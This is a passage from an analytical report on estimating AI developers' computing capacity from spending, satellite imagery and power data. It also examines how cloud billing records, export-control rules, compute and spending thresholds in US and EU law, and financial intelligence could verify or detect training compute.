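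Unclear definitions are a less visible problem. SpaceX reported that its AI business spent about $1.8 billion more on "infrastructure and cloud computing" in 2025 than in 2024. If the whole increase had been spent on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would have added about 106,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks much of the increase was depreciation on networks and buildings, and its median estimate for all the compute SpaceXAI used outside the two Colossus sites is only 61,000 H100e. Differing definitions could also explain the 7% gap between Anthropic's leaked and official totals.

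Minimum payments can also inflate a bill. According to Dina, about 80% of Anthropic's $518 billion in commitments either can't be cancelled or require payment regardless of use. If Anthropic's spending with Google falls below the minimum, it has to pay the difference. This causes no error in an estimate of available capacity if the unused chips remain available to Anthropic, but if Google has rented them to someone else, the formula counts chips that Anthropic doesn't have.

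A developer's cash payments understate its compute if it pays for some of that compute with credits or shares. For example, a cloud company might invest in a developer partly by giving it credits for computing time, or a supplier might accept shares instead of cash. The developer's reported expense should reflect its compute more accurately, because accountants normally assign a value to such payments, but that value depends on what the credits or shares are worth. The expense is therefore the better figure to use when both are available.

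Prices between related companies are harder to correct. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, investor, customer and competitor of Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal in which Amazon invests $5 billion, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic commits to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's capacity over ten years. Amazon could in principle overpay for the shares and recover the money by charging more for compute, or charge less for compute to protect its stake.

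The first effect is limited in size. If the whole $5 billion were a disguised rebate, it would be 5% of the $100 billion, and the full $25 billion would be 25%. The real distortion is probably far smaller, because Amazon receives valuable shares for its money. The opposite effect, a price kept low, has no such limit, but Amazon would be giving up money that other customers were willing to pay.

### How independent the checks are

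Agreement between two estimates is strong evidence only if a mistake in one would not also affect the other. If two estimates each have an error factor of 1.4 and their errors are unrelated, their average has an error factor of about 1.27. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error factor of 1.34.

The two estimates of OpenAI's compute are fairly close to independent, because one relies on rental prices and the other on chips' power consumption. But both use figures that come from OpenAI, and both may leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI also chose its preferred reading of the power figures partly because the alternative gave a surprisingly small fleet. If the fleet seemed small because of OpenAI's spending, the later agreement between the power and spending estimates is slightly weaker evidence that they are accurate.

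The cross-checks for Anthropic overlap more. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi support the total of 1.19 million H100e, but Epoch AI had already used them to choose the share of Trainium2 in the fleet. The watts it assumes for each chip and the 14% it adds for network equipment both come from its own research on data centres. That 14% could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 35%. At 35%, the number of chips per megawatt would be 16% lower for OpenAI, for Anthropic and for most other sites that researchers measure by their power, so comparing these estimates with each other wouldn't reveal the mistake.

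Epoch AI also draws on SemiAnalysis's figures for its rental prices, its view of custom chips' costs and its estimates of how Google and Meta divide their fleets. If a second research group buys the same data, its estimate would add less evidence than it seems to.

Epoch AI's own earlier estimates provide even less confirmation. It had guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its later medians add up to 3.6 million. Its view was stable, but both estimates relied on much of the same evidence.

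Contracts that state both a price and a number of chips, such as Google's with SpaceX, are better tests because the seller knows how many chips it is renting out. Amazon's disclosure of its Trainium2 count was another good test, and the earlier estimate turned out to be far too high. Researchers have only a handful of such cases, mostly for Nvidia chips and unusually large customers.

### Satellite images, permits and electricity meters

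Physical evidence is the most independent check on estimates from financial records, since a mistake in a company's accounts doesn't change the number of cooling fans on a data center's roof. It also becomes available at different times than financial records do.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it often misses | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases and loans | Money or megawatts, tenant, planned dates | Type and number of chips | Often a year or more before operation |
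| Permits | Planned generators, turbines and buildings | Changes of plan, chips, user | Before and during construction |
| Satellite images | Progress of building work, cooling equipment | Chips, user, hidden cooling | From the clearing of the land |
| Company accounts | What a company spent or earned | Location and purpose | Weeks after the end of a quarter |
| Electricity meters | Power actually drawn | Owner, user, loads hidden behind larger ones | As soon as the chips are switched on |

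AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres need cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, measures them, and estimates how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

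Epoch AI's model isn't always so accurate. When its results could be compared with another figure, such as power inferred from a known number of chips, they ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure, after some tuning on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 90% range used above, the factor would be about 1.5. An estimate of a single site from space is therefore about as uncertain as an estimate of a developer's whole fleet from its cloud bill, although errors at different sites should partly cancel when the sites are added together.

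Combining several physical sources gives more accurate estimates. Epoch AI found six sources for the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Identifying the equipment correctly matters more than measuring it precisely. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts. It rejected the result because the building was too small for that much power. Financial records would also have been a reason to doubt it. At Epoch AI's usual estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would have cost $57 billion, about half of Microsoft's capital spending in 2025.

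Satellite images can also correct financial records, particularly on timing. SpaceX disclosed about 1.0 gigawatt of capacity for 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for the previous December. Epoch AI estimated from images that Colossus II still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January, so it had probably contributed little or nothing by the end of 2025. A researcher working from SpaceX's purchases alone could easily have counted the cluster too early.

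Coverage is a bigger limitation. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its data centre database contained 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious cooling outside. Chip makers' sales include the chips at these sites, so financial records are better for estimating the world total. Epoch AI used its own estimates of chip sales to calculate the 46%. It also uses its chip ownership data to guess which chips a site contains when nobody has disclosed them, so its figures for a site's power are a more independent check on the financial estimates than its figures for H100e.

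Electricity meters can detect much smaller sites than satellites, which readily detect those above about 10 megawatts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a group of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. It would also run day and night, unlike most businesses. Utilities could often notice it from the customer's meter or from equipment on the local power line, unless the operator hid it behind the meter of a much larger customer.

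Meters improve accuracy mainly because they record the power that equipment actually uses. Leases and cooling equipment show only what a site could support, and a customer may pay for chips that sit idle. Converting a measured load into a number of chips still requires care, because servers can draw less than their rated power. Parshall assumes that H100 servers running AI jobs draw about 80% of it. If so, dividing the measured load by the rated power would miss about a fifth of the chips.

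The pattern of a data centre's power use may show whether its chips are being used for training or inference. Parshall cites work by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who found that the two produce different patterns, and reports that training can also be recognised further up the grid. If this works at large commercial sites, it would address the largest error in the ranking above, which comes from estimating how much of a fleet's compute went to a particular training run. But utilities hold the detailed readings, and outside researchers can't normally get them.

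None of the physical methods identifies the customer, so they can't show how Colossus II is divided between Anthropic and SpaceXAI, or Google's fleet between DeepMind and the rest of the company.

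## Cloud billing records and spending thresholds in regulation

A cloud company's billing records identify a data centre's customers, which satellite images and electricity meters can't do. They also give the type of chip and the exact number of hours, which outsiders have to infer from a total. A regulator with access to these records could avoid much of the guesswork in the earlier estimates. Financial records also matter because, under some laws, a developer's earnings or training costs determine whether it must comply.

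### Records that cloud companies already keep

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Cloud companies would keep records on the few customers with enough chips to train leading models, check what those customers tell the regulator, and stop serving them where the law required it. The proposal relies mostly on data that cloud companies already have.

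| Data | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, location | Yes | Often |
| Type of chip and hours billed | Yes | Hardly ever |
| A cluster's power use and network traffic | Yes | Partly, by running less efficiently |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, by running less efficiently |
| Code and training data | No | Does not apply |

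A cloud bill records the hours used more reliably than it identifies the customer. A customer using a shell company could receive a bill with accurate hours, so billing records are of limited use to a regulator unless someone also checks identities.

Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to a company's internal use, so Google, for example, would have to keep records on Google DeepMind as if it were a customer.

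### Estimating a customer's compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed, and they describe two versions. The theoretical version needs only billing data and applies the training-run formula using an assumed utilisation. The empirical version uses hardware measurements, such as counts of executed instructions, memory traffic, or power consumption.

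The theoretical version gives an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, if the assumed utilisation is high enough. Few customers of any cloud company have enough chips to train a leading model, so a regulator could use even this rough estimate to identify which customers to examine more closely.

The regulator would have to specify which peak speed to use. Heim and colleagues give the example of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a common legal threshold, that uses 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's usual 16-bit peak and the same utilisation, those chips would perform almost 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold. Two cloud companies that both followed the formula correctly could report very different totals for the same customer if one used the 16-bit peak and the other used the 8-bit peak.

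For the largest customers, the total alone is weak evidence of a training run above the threshold. Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX covered roughly 516,000 H100e. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, these could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six days, so Anthropic would exceed the threshold many times a year even if it used the chips only to answer customers' questions.

A cloud company could distinguish training from other work by looking at usage patterns. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular traffic between them and exchanges little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers who built such classifiers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre.

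Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large workloads, of which ten are training runs that it must report. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other workloads. Heim and colleagues suggest also asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up when the classifier is unsure. That seems manageable for 60 workloads, but customers would have to give up some privacy.

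### Auditing what each customer receives

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turned compute accounting into a procedure that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could adopt within about a year. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It could, for example, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if the company limited how much compute it supplied to certain customers. A "compute provisioning audit" would check whether it had kept to the limit:

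1. The cloud company collects its records of which chips it allocated to each customer, along with billing or usage records and any measurements of utilisation or power.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula for a training run. Where it has no measured utilisation, it applies a default to the billed chip-hours or makes an estimate from power consumption.
3. It adds up all of the customer's jobs and compares the result with the total hours billed.
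4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

Suppose the allocation records show that a customer had 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At a default utilisation of 40%, that is 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the bill covers only 19 million hours, the missing 2.6 million are equivalent to 1,200 chips running for the whole period. The auditor would have to find out whether the cloud company gave the customer a refund for breakdowns or left some of the work off the bill.

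The choice of default matters more than a gap of that size. If the customer's real utilisation was 25%, the 40% default overstates its compute by 60%. A regulator that wants to be sure of catching violations should nevertheless set the default high. A customer whose estimated compute is under the limit at a high default is almost certainly under it, and one whose estimate is over the limit has a reason to let the cloud company measure its utilisation.

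Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as novel, meaning that nobody uses them yet for export controls or in other verification systems. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning that the audits provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated customer could evade them. They also rate the audits as relatively invasive, meaning that they require limited access to a company's systems. These ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them.

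A rating of medium effectiveness seems fair, or even slightly generous, because the cloud company supplies both sets of records that the auditor compares. A company that wanted to protect a valuable customer could alter both. The auditor could make this harder by checking the totals against the company's size. A company with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours to sell in 90 days. If its reports account for only 60 million but its revenue implies that nearly all the chips were busy, it has probably left out a customer.

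Reporting twice a year also makes the audits slow. A 90-day training run that started just after one report would finish about three months before the next. The audits could therefore support penalties after a violation, but would rarely stop one. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could instead report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would be faster and reveal less about ordinary customers, but would rely more on the companies' judgement.

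### Customers who use several cloud companies

A customer can stay below a limit at each of several cloud companies while exceeding it in total. How easy this is to detect depends on whether the customer uses the companies in turn or all at once.

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If a customer trains for 30 days at each of three cloud companies, each company records only 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But each company also sees the customer using 32,500 chips at once, which is suspicious in itself. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the rate of computation as well as the total.

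If the customer spreads the run over all three companies at once, each sees only about 10,800 chips, and both the rate and the total look modest. But the three parts would have to exchange data regularly, and cloud companies already measure the data entering and leaving a cluster. A company could tell from this traffic that the customer was also using chips elsewhere, but not how many.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information about customers, as American banks do under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act. That provision lets banks tell each other about suspected money laundering and protects them from being sued for doing so. Cloud companies could share their information through a common platform that matches customers' identities and adds up their chip-hours.

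Combining a customer's rentals across cloud companies would work only if the companies could recognise the same customer under different names, which requires good identity checks. Cloud companies are also competitors, and a list of who rents how many chips from whom would be commercially valuable. A regulator or independent body could hold the data and notify the companies only when a customer's combined total was too high.

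A lower reporting threshold would reduce the need for sharing, but it would cover many more customers. To catch a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run split evenly among ten companies, the threshold would have to be about 7 million H100-hours a quarter, which is what a customer with around 3,200 H100s uses.

### Know-your-customer rules in the United States

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of all their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Critics had argued that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, threaten privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues preferred a scheme that would cover only the largest AI customers, including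 American ones.

The United States now regulates some foreign cloud customers through export controls. BIS had previously concluded, in 2009 and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could generally rent one in Malaysia.

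A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed part of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such companies must also identify their end users.

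The rule defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. The GB200s would fill just over four racks.

Renting 760 H100s costs about $18 million a year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than the leading developers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could rent 670,000 H100e remotely in 2026, nearly 900 times the threshold and enough to increase its total AI compute by about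 60%.

The threshold measures capacity at one moment, so a monthly total on a bill isn't enough to check compliance. A customer that rents 3,000 H100s for one week is billed for fewer chip-hours than one that rents 760 for a month, but only the first clearly exceeds the threshold. Data centres will need to keep their allocation records as well.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources over a network. This makes it harder for an operator to divide one customer's chips among its own sites. As the firm describes it, though, the rule doesn't add up what a customer rents from unrelated operators. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators without any of them needing a licence. Avellar and Grunewald found the same weakness in their audits.

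Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January, so the threshold could still change. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as aligning the rules for remote access with those for physical shipments.

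The legal basis is less secure than the one for physical shipments. Existing law lets BIS control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, so the new rule regulates the chips rather than the rental. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not voted by 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Tang still reported only the House vote.

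The Senate's version is narrower because it covers customers who rent hardware directly, but not those who train a model on a platform that the cloud company manages. IAPS recommends including such platforms because a customer can train the same model either way. Including them would complicate the accounting, since managed services often charge by the job or by the amount of text processed, so the cloud company would have to work out the chip-hours from its own logs.

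A third measure, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Two members of the House introduced it in June, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). None of the three measures would by itself make cloud companies report each customer's FLOP.

### Training compute in the European Union

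The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose a systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on their developers. The Act sets no spending threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for developers of these models accept either of the two methods that the DeepSeek-V3 example combined. One estimates compute from chips and time, and the other from the model's parameters and training data.

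A developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. Billing records alone would not usually be accurate enough. Denain and Wu's range for utilisation in pre-training, 15–35%, is 25% plus or minus 40% of that value, which exceeds the permitted error even before any uncertainty about the hours is included. But the developer knows its own utilisation and the size of its model, so it could use the bill to prove the chip-hours and its own measurements for the rest.

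The bill for the final run would also be incomplete, because the guidelines count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating much of the developer's synthetic data. A developer that had another company produce the data would need that company's records too.

### Thresholds in dollars

American states have combined a threshold in FLOP with one in money, although the type of money threshold has changed.

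| Law or bill | Threshold for the model | Threshold in money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a cost above $100 million | Developer's total training cost for frontier models above $100 million | Signed in December 2025, since amended |
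| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them. The thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model would have been lower, at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $10 million.

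The RAISE Act originally used the same combination for models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The Act also had a $5 million threshold for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output and reach similar capabilities.

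Legislators then replaced the spending test for developers with SB 53's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Summaries from the time of the signing can therefore be misleading. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts New York's $100 million in compute spending with California's $500 million in revenue, a difference the amendment removed.

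In both California and New York, a developer now counts as a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and as a "large" one if its revenue also exceeds $500 million. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says that large developers must publish safety protocols. California's SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large technology company can't avoid the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

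In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating the largest developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. They suggested covering companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion. They reasoned that many risks come from how a company behaves, including how it uses models internally and protects its secrets, and that a threshold for a single training run soon goes out of date as training methods change.

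### How prices move the threshold

An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour. Therefore:

> 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP ÷ 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per hour = about 70 million H100-hours
>
> 70 million hours × $2 = $140 million

SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have exempted some models that passed its 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP test, but only at prices below about $1.42 an hour. Above that price, training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at this utilisation costs more than $100 million.

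| Price per H100-hour | Source of the price | Cost of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | FLOP for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | Three-year rental, August 2025 | $91 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| $2.00 | Typical assumption for 2024 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $2.74 | Transaction index, October 2026 | $192 million | 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | $248 million | 4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
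| $4.50 | Google's contract with SpaceX, per H100e | $316 million | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The amount of compute that $100 million buys therefore varies by a factor of 3.5 across prices that developers or cloud companies have quoted over about two years. "Average market price" is also ambiguous. The two October 2026 figures differ by 29%, and a developer near the threshold could choose whichever figure kept it exempt.

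Technical choices affect the cost of a training run as much as prices do. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs $160 million at 35% utilisation, but only $70 million if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers at 40% of the higher 8-bit peak. A well-run 8-bit training run could therefore have reached SB 1047's compute threshold and still have been exempt because its cost fell below the bill's spending threshold.

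Small thresholds are just as sensitive to the price of a GPU-hour. A distilled model that took as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's final run would have cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, above the RAISE Act's original $5 million threshold. At $1.30, it would have cost $3.6 million and been exempt.

### Whether money is a good trigger

Accountants already check revenue and total spending, and they can do so without settling questions about utilisation or number formats. The cost of a single training run is much harder to verify, and SB 1047 would have relied on each developer's reasonable assessment of that cost.

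A threshold on research spending also covers work that a threshold on a single training run misses. GPT-4.5's final run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but GPT-5's probably did not, even though GPT-5 was the newer flagship and OpenAI was spending more on research compute overall. A $1 billion threshold on research compute spending would have covered OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025 but not MiniMax or Z.ai, judging by the research compute they disclosed.

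Spending thresholds also protect small organisations. If the price of compute falls, universities and start-ups that can't easily pay for lawyers and safety reports could afford enough compute to cross a fixed FLOP threshold, but a spending threshold would still exempt them.

But it would exempt them even if their models were as dangerous as those the law was written for. This is the strongest objection when a law is meant to control dangerous models, because a model's capabilities don't depend on what its developer paid for the chips. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous.

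Accounting choices can also move a company across a threshold without any change in what it does. Suppose a developer's customers spend $1 billion a year on its models through cloud companies. The developer would have $1 billion of revenue under Anthropic's gross accounting but $200 million under OpenAI's former net accounting, too little to count as a large developer. Spreading research costs over several years creates a similar problem for measuring research spending.

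A money threshold still seems reasonable for company-wide duties, such as publishing a safety protocol, because larger companies can bear more of a burden. Revenue is a questionable measure, though, because AI developers often spend heavily on compute long before they have many customers. Reflection AI, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.8 billion a year for perhaps 46,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in just over two months. A training run of that size would make Reflection AI a frontier developer under California and New York law, but not a large one until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The spending test that New York removed would have covered the company immediately, because the run would cost well over $100 million.

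## Financial intelligence for finding undeclared computing capacity

Some owners of AI chips try to conceal them, such as a company that has smuggled chips past export controls or a government secretly training models in breach of an international agreement. These owners publish no accounts, and because they don't rent their chips, no cloud company has billing records for them. But they had to buy the chips from someone, and authorities can obtain bank and sales records that outside researchers never see. Financial intelligence means using such records to detect hidden activity.

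Finding undeclared computing capacity requires a more complete count than estimating a known company's fleet. An estimate of Google's chips can be 20% too low and still be good, but authorities who have found 80% of a country's chips may have missed the only cluster they were looking for.

### Matching payments, shipments and declarations

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. It suggests that governments could make banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers. The payments would then be compared with customs data. If a region's imports of AI chips suddenly rose far above what its declared data centres needed, that would point to a violation.

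Investigators can combine payment records, which show who paid and how much, with customs entries, which show what crossed the border. Each is incomplete alone, because payment records often don't show what was bought and the importer on a customs entry may be only an intermediary. If a bank reports a $40 million payment to a server maker, the customs service can search its entries for the name and amount. The match will rarely be exact, because the payment and the shipment may be months apart and one payment may cover several shipments.

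*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from sellers' records instead. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement led by the United States and China to halt development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to declare it. Authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and check them against the declarations. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even with classified government projects, which will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

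They also rate how useful each method would be for clusters of different sizes:

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records, used by a country's own authorities | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Sales records, used by international inspectors | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
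| Electricity monitoring, by international inspectors | Very | Very | – | – | – |

These ratings are untested judgements. The rating in the second row looks generous, because Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might see only samples of the sales data, while domestic authorities would have complete records.

Samples can still work well, though. Suppose a country's buyers have 100,000 H100s and have hidden 800 of them. Inspectors pick chips at random from the sales records and ask to see each one:

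> chance of picking at least one hidden chip = 1 − (1 − hidden share)<sup>chips checked</sup>

If 0.8% of the chips are hidden, checking 373 chips chosen at random from the sales records gives a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden chip. If 8,000 are hidden, or about 8%, checking 36 is enough for the same chance. Both figures assume that the sales records are complete and that the owner can't pass off another chip as the missing one.

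Comparing total chips sold with total chips in declared clusters would be much less effective than matching records buyer by buyer. If 100,000 chips arrive at a steady pace over a year and each takes one quarter to enter service, about 25,000 will not be running at the end of the year. A gap of 8,000 between the totals would therefore be very weak evidence of undeclared capacity. Matching by buyer avoids this problem because a chip in a warehouse still has an owner who can show it to inspectors.

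Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so there may be no single large site to find. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because authorities first have to locate the older ones.

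Anyone could try a weaker version with open records. Company registers, shipping data, public tenders, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements can each provide weak evidence that someone is assembling a cluster. A database could link the evidence about one company or site, as a bank links one customer's transactions. But a lawful data centre leaves the same evidence. The database would be good at finding data centres, but its users would still need a list of declared ones to know which to investigate.

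### What banks already report

Banks already look for other kinds of crime in this way. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it has reason to suspect that a transaction involves illegal funds, lacks an apparent lawful purpose or helps someone commit a crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and the bank keeps the supporting documents for five years in case investigators want them.

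Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which a single report from a bank led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, multiple arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. But a bank has much less reason to suspect purchases of AI chips, because most of them are lawful, while bribery is always illegal.

Banks must already report suspected violations of export controls. FinCEN and BIS first asked banks to watch for violations related to Russia and Belarus in June 2022. They extended the request to the rest of the world in November 2023 with a joint notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), which asks banks to put the code "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in relevant reports. Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023) reports that Matthew Axelrod,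 then BIS's head of export enforcement, expected the code to lead to more investigations and more additions to the Entity List of restricted foreign parties.

The notice includes AI chips and GPUs among the goods that banks should scrutinise. Its warning signs include:

- goods that don't fit the buyer's line of business;
- a customer who pays far more than the market price;
- a customer who won't identify the end user or the company's owners;
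- a company with little or no presence on the web;
- a last-minute change in the route of a payment that was due to come from a country of concern.

How much a bank knows about a transaction depends on its role. A bank that finances a trade may have the contract, the export documents and the buyer's statement of how it will use the goods. A bank that only transfers the money may see little more than the names of the two parties and the amount, in which case a payment for GPU servers looks like any other payment to the same supplier.

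In October 2024, BIS published guidance on banks' own duties under the export regulations. One of these regulations, General Prohibition 10, applies when someone knows that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. It forbids anyone, American or foreign, to finance, buy, sell or move the goods (Crowell & Moring, *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations*, 2024). According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce’s BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, the guidance appeared to be the first in which BIS formally indicated that it could take action against banks directly, including foreign ones.

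BIS's GP 10 guidance recommends that financial institutions check customers and keep reviewing their transactions, and it specifies which kinds of real-time screening count as good practice. WTTL's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions* quotes Axelrod's reason for involving banks: "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction."

None of these instructions is specifically about AI chips. FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* page lists alerts and notices up to June 2026, none of which mentions AI chips in its title. The 2023 notice covers chips along with quantum technology, aerospace equipment and much else. An alert that gave typical prices for AI servers and named the main distributors would help banks recognise these purchases.

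### How visible a purchase would be

Whether a bank or customs service could notice a secret cluster depends on how much the cluster costs. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak for a year performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so:

> 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP ÷ 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per chip = about 800 H100s

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an H100 at $25,000, or about $50,000 with the server and networking multipliers given earlier. The power figures below use about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100.

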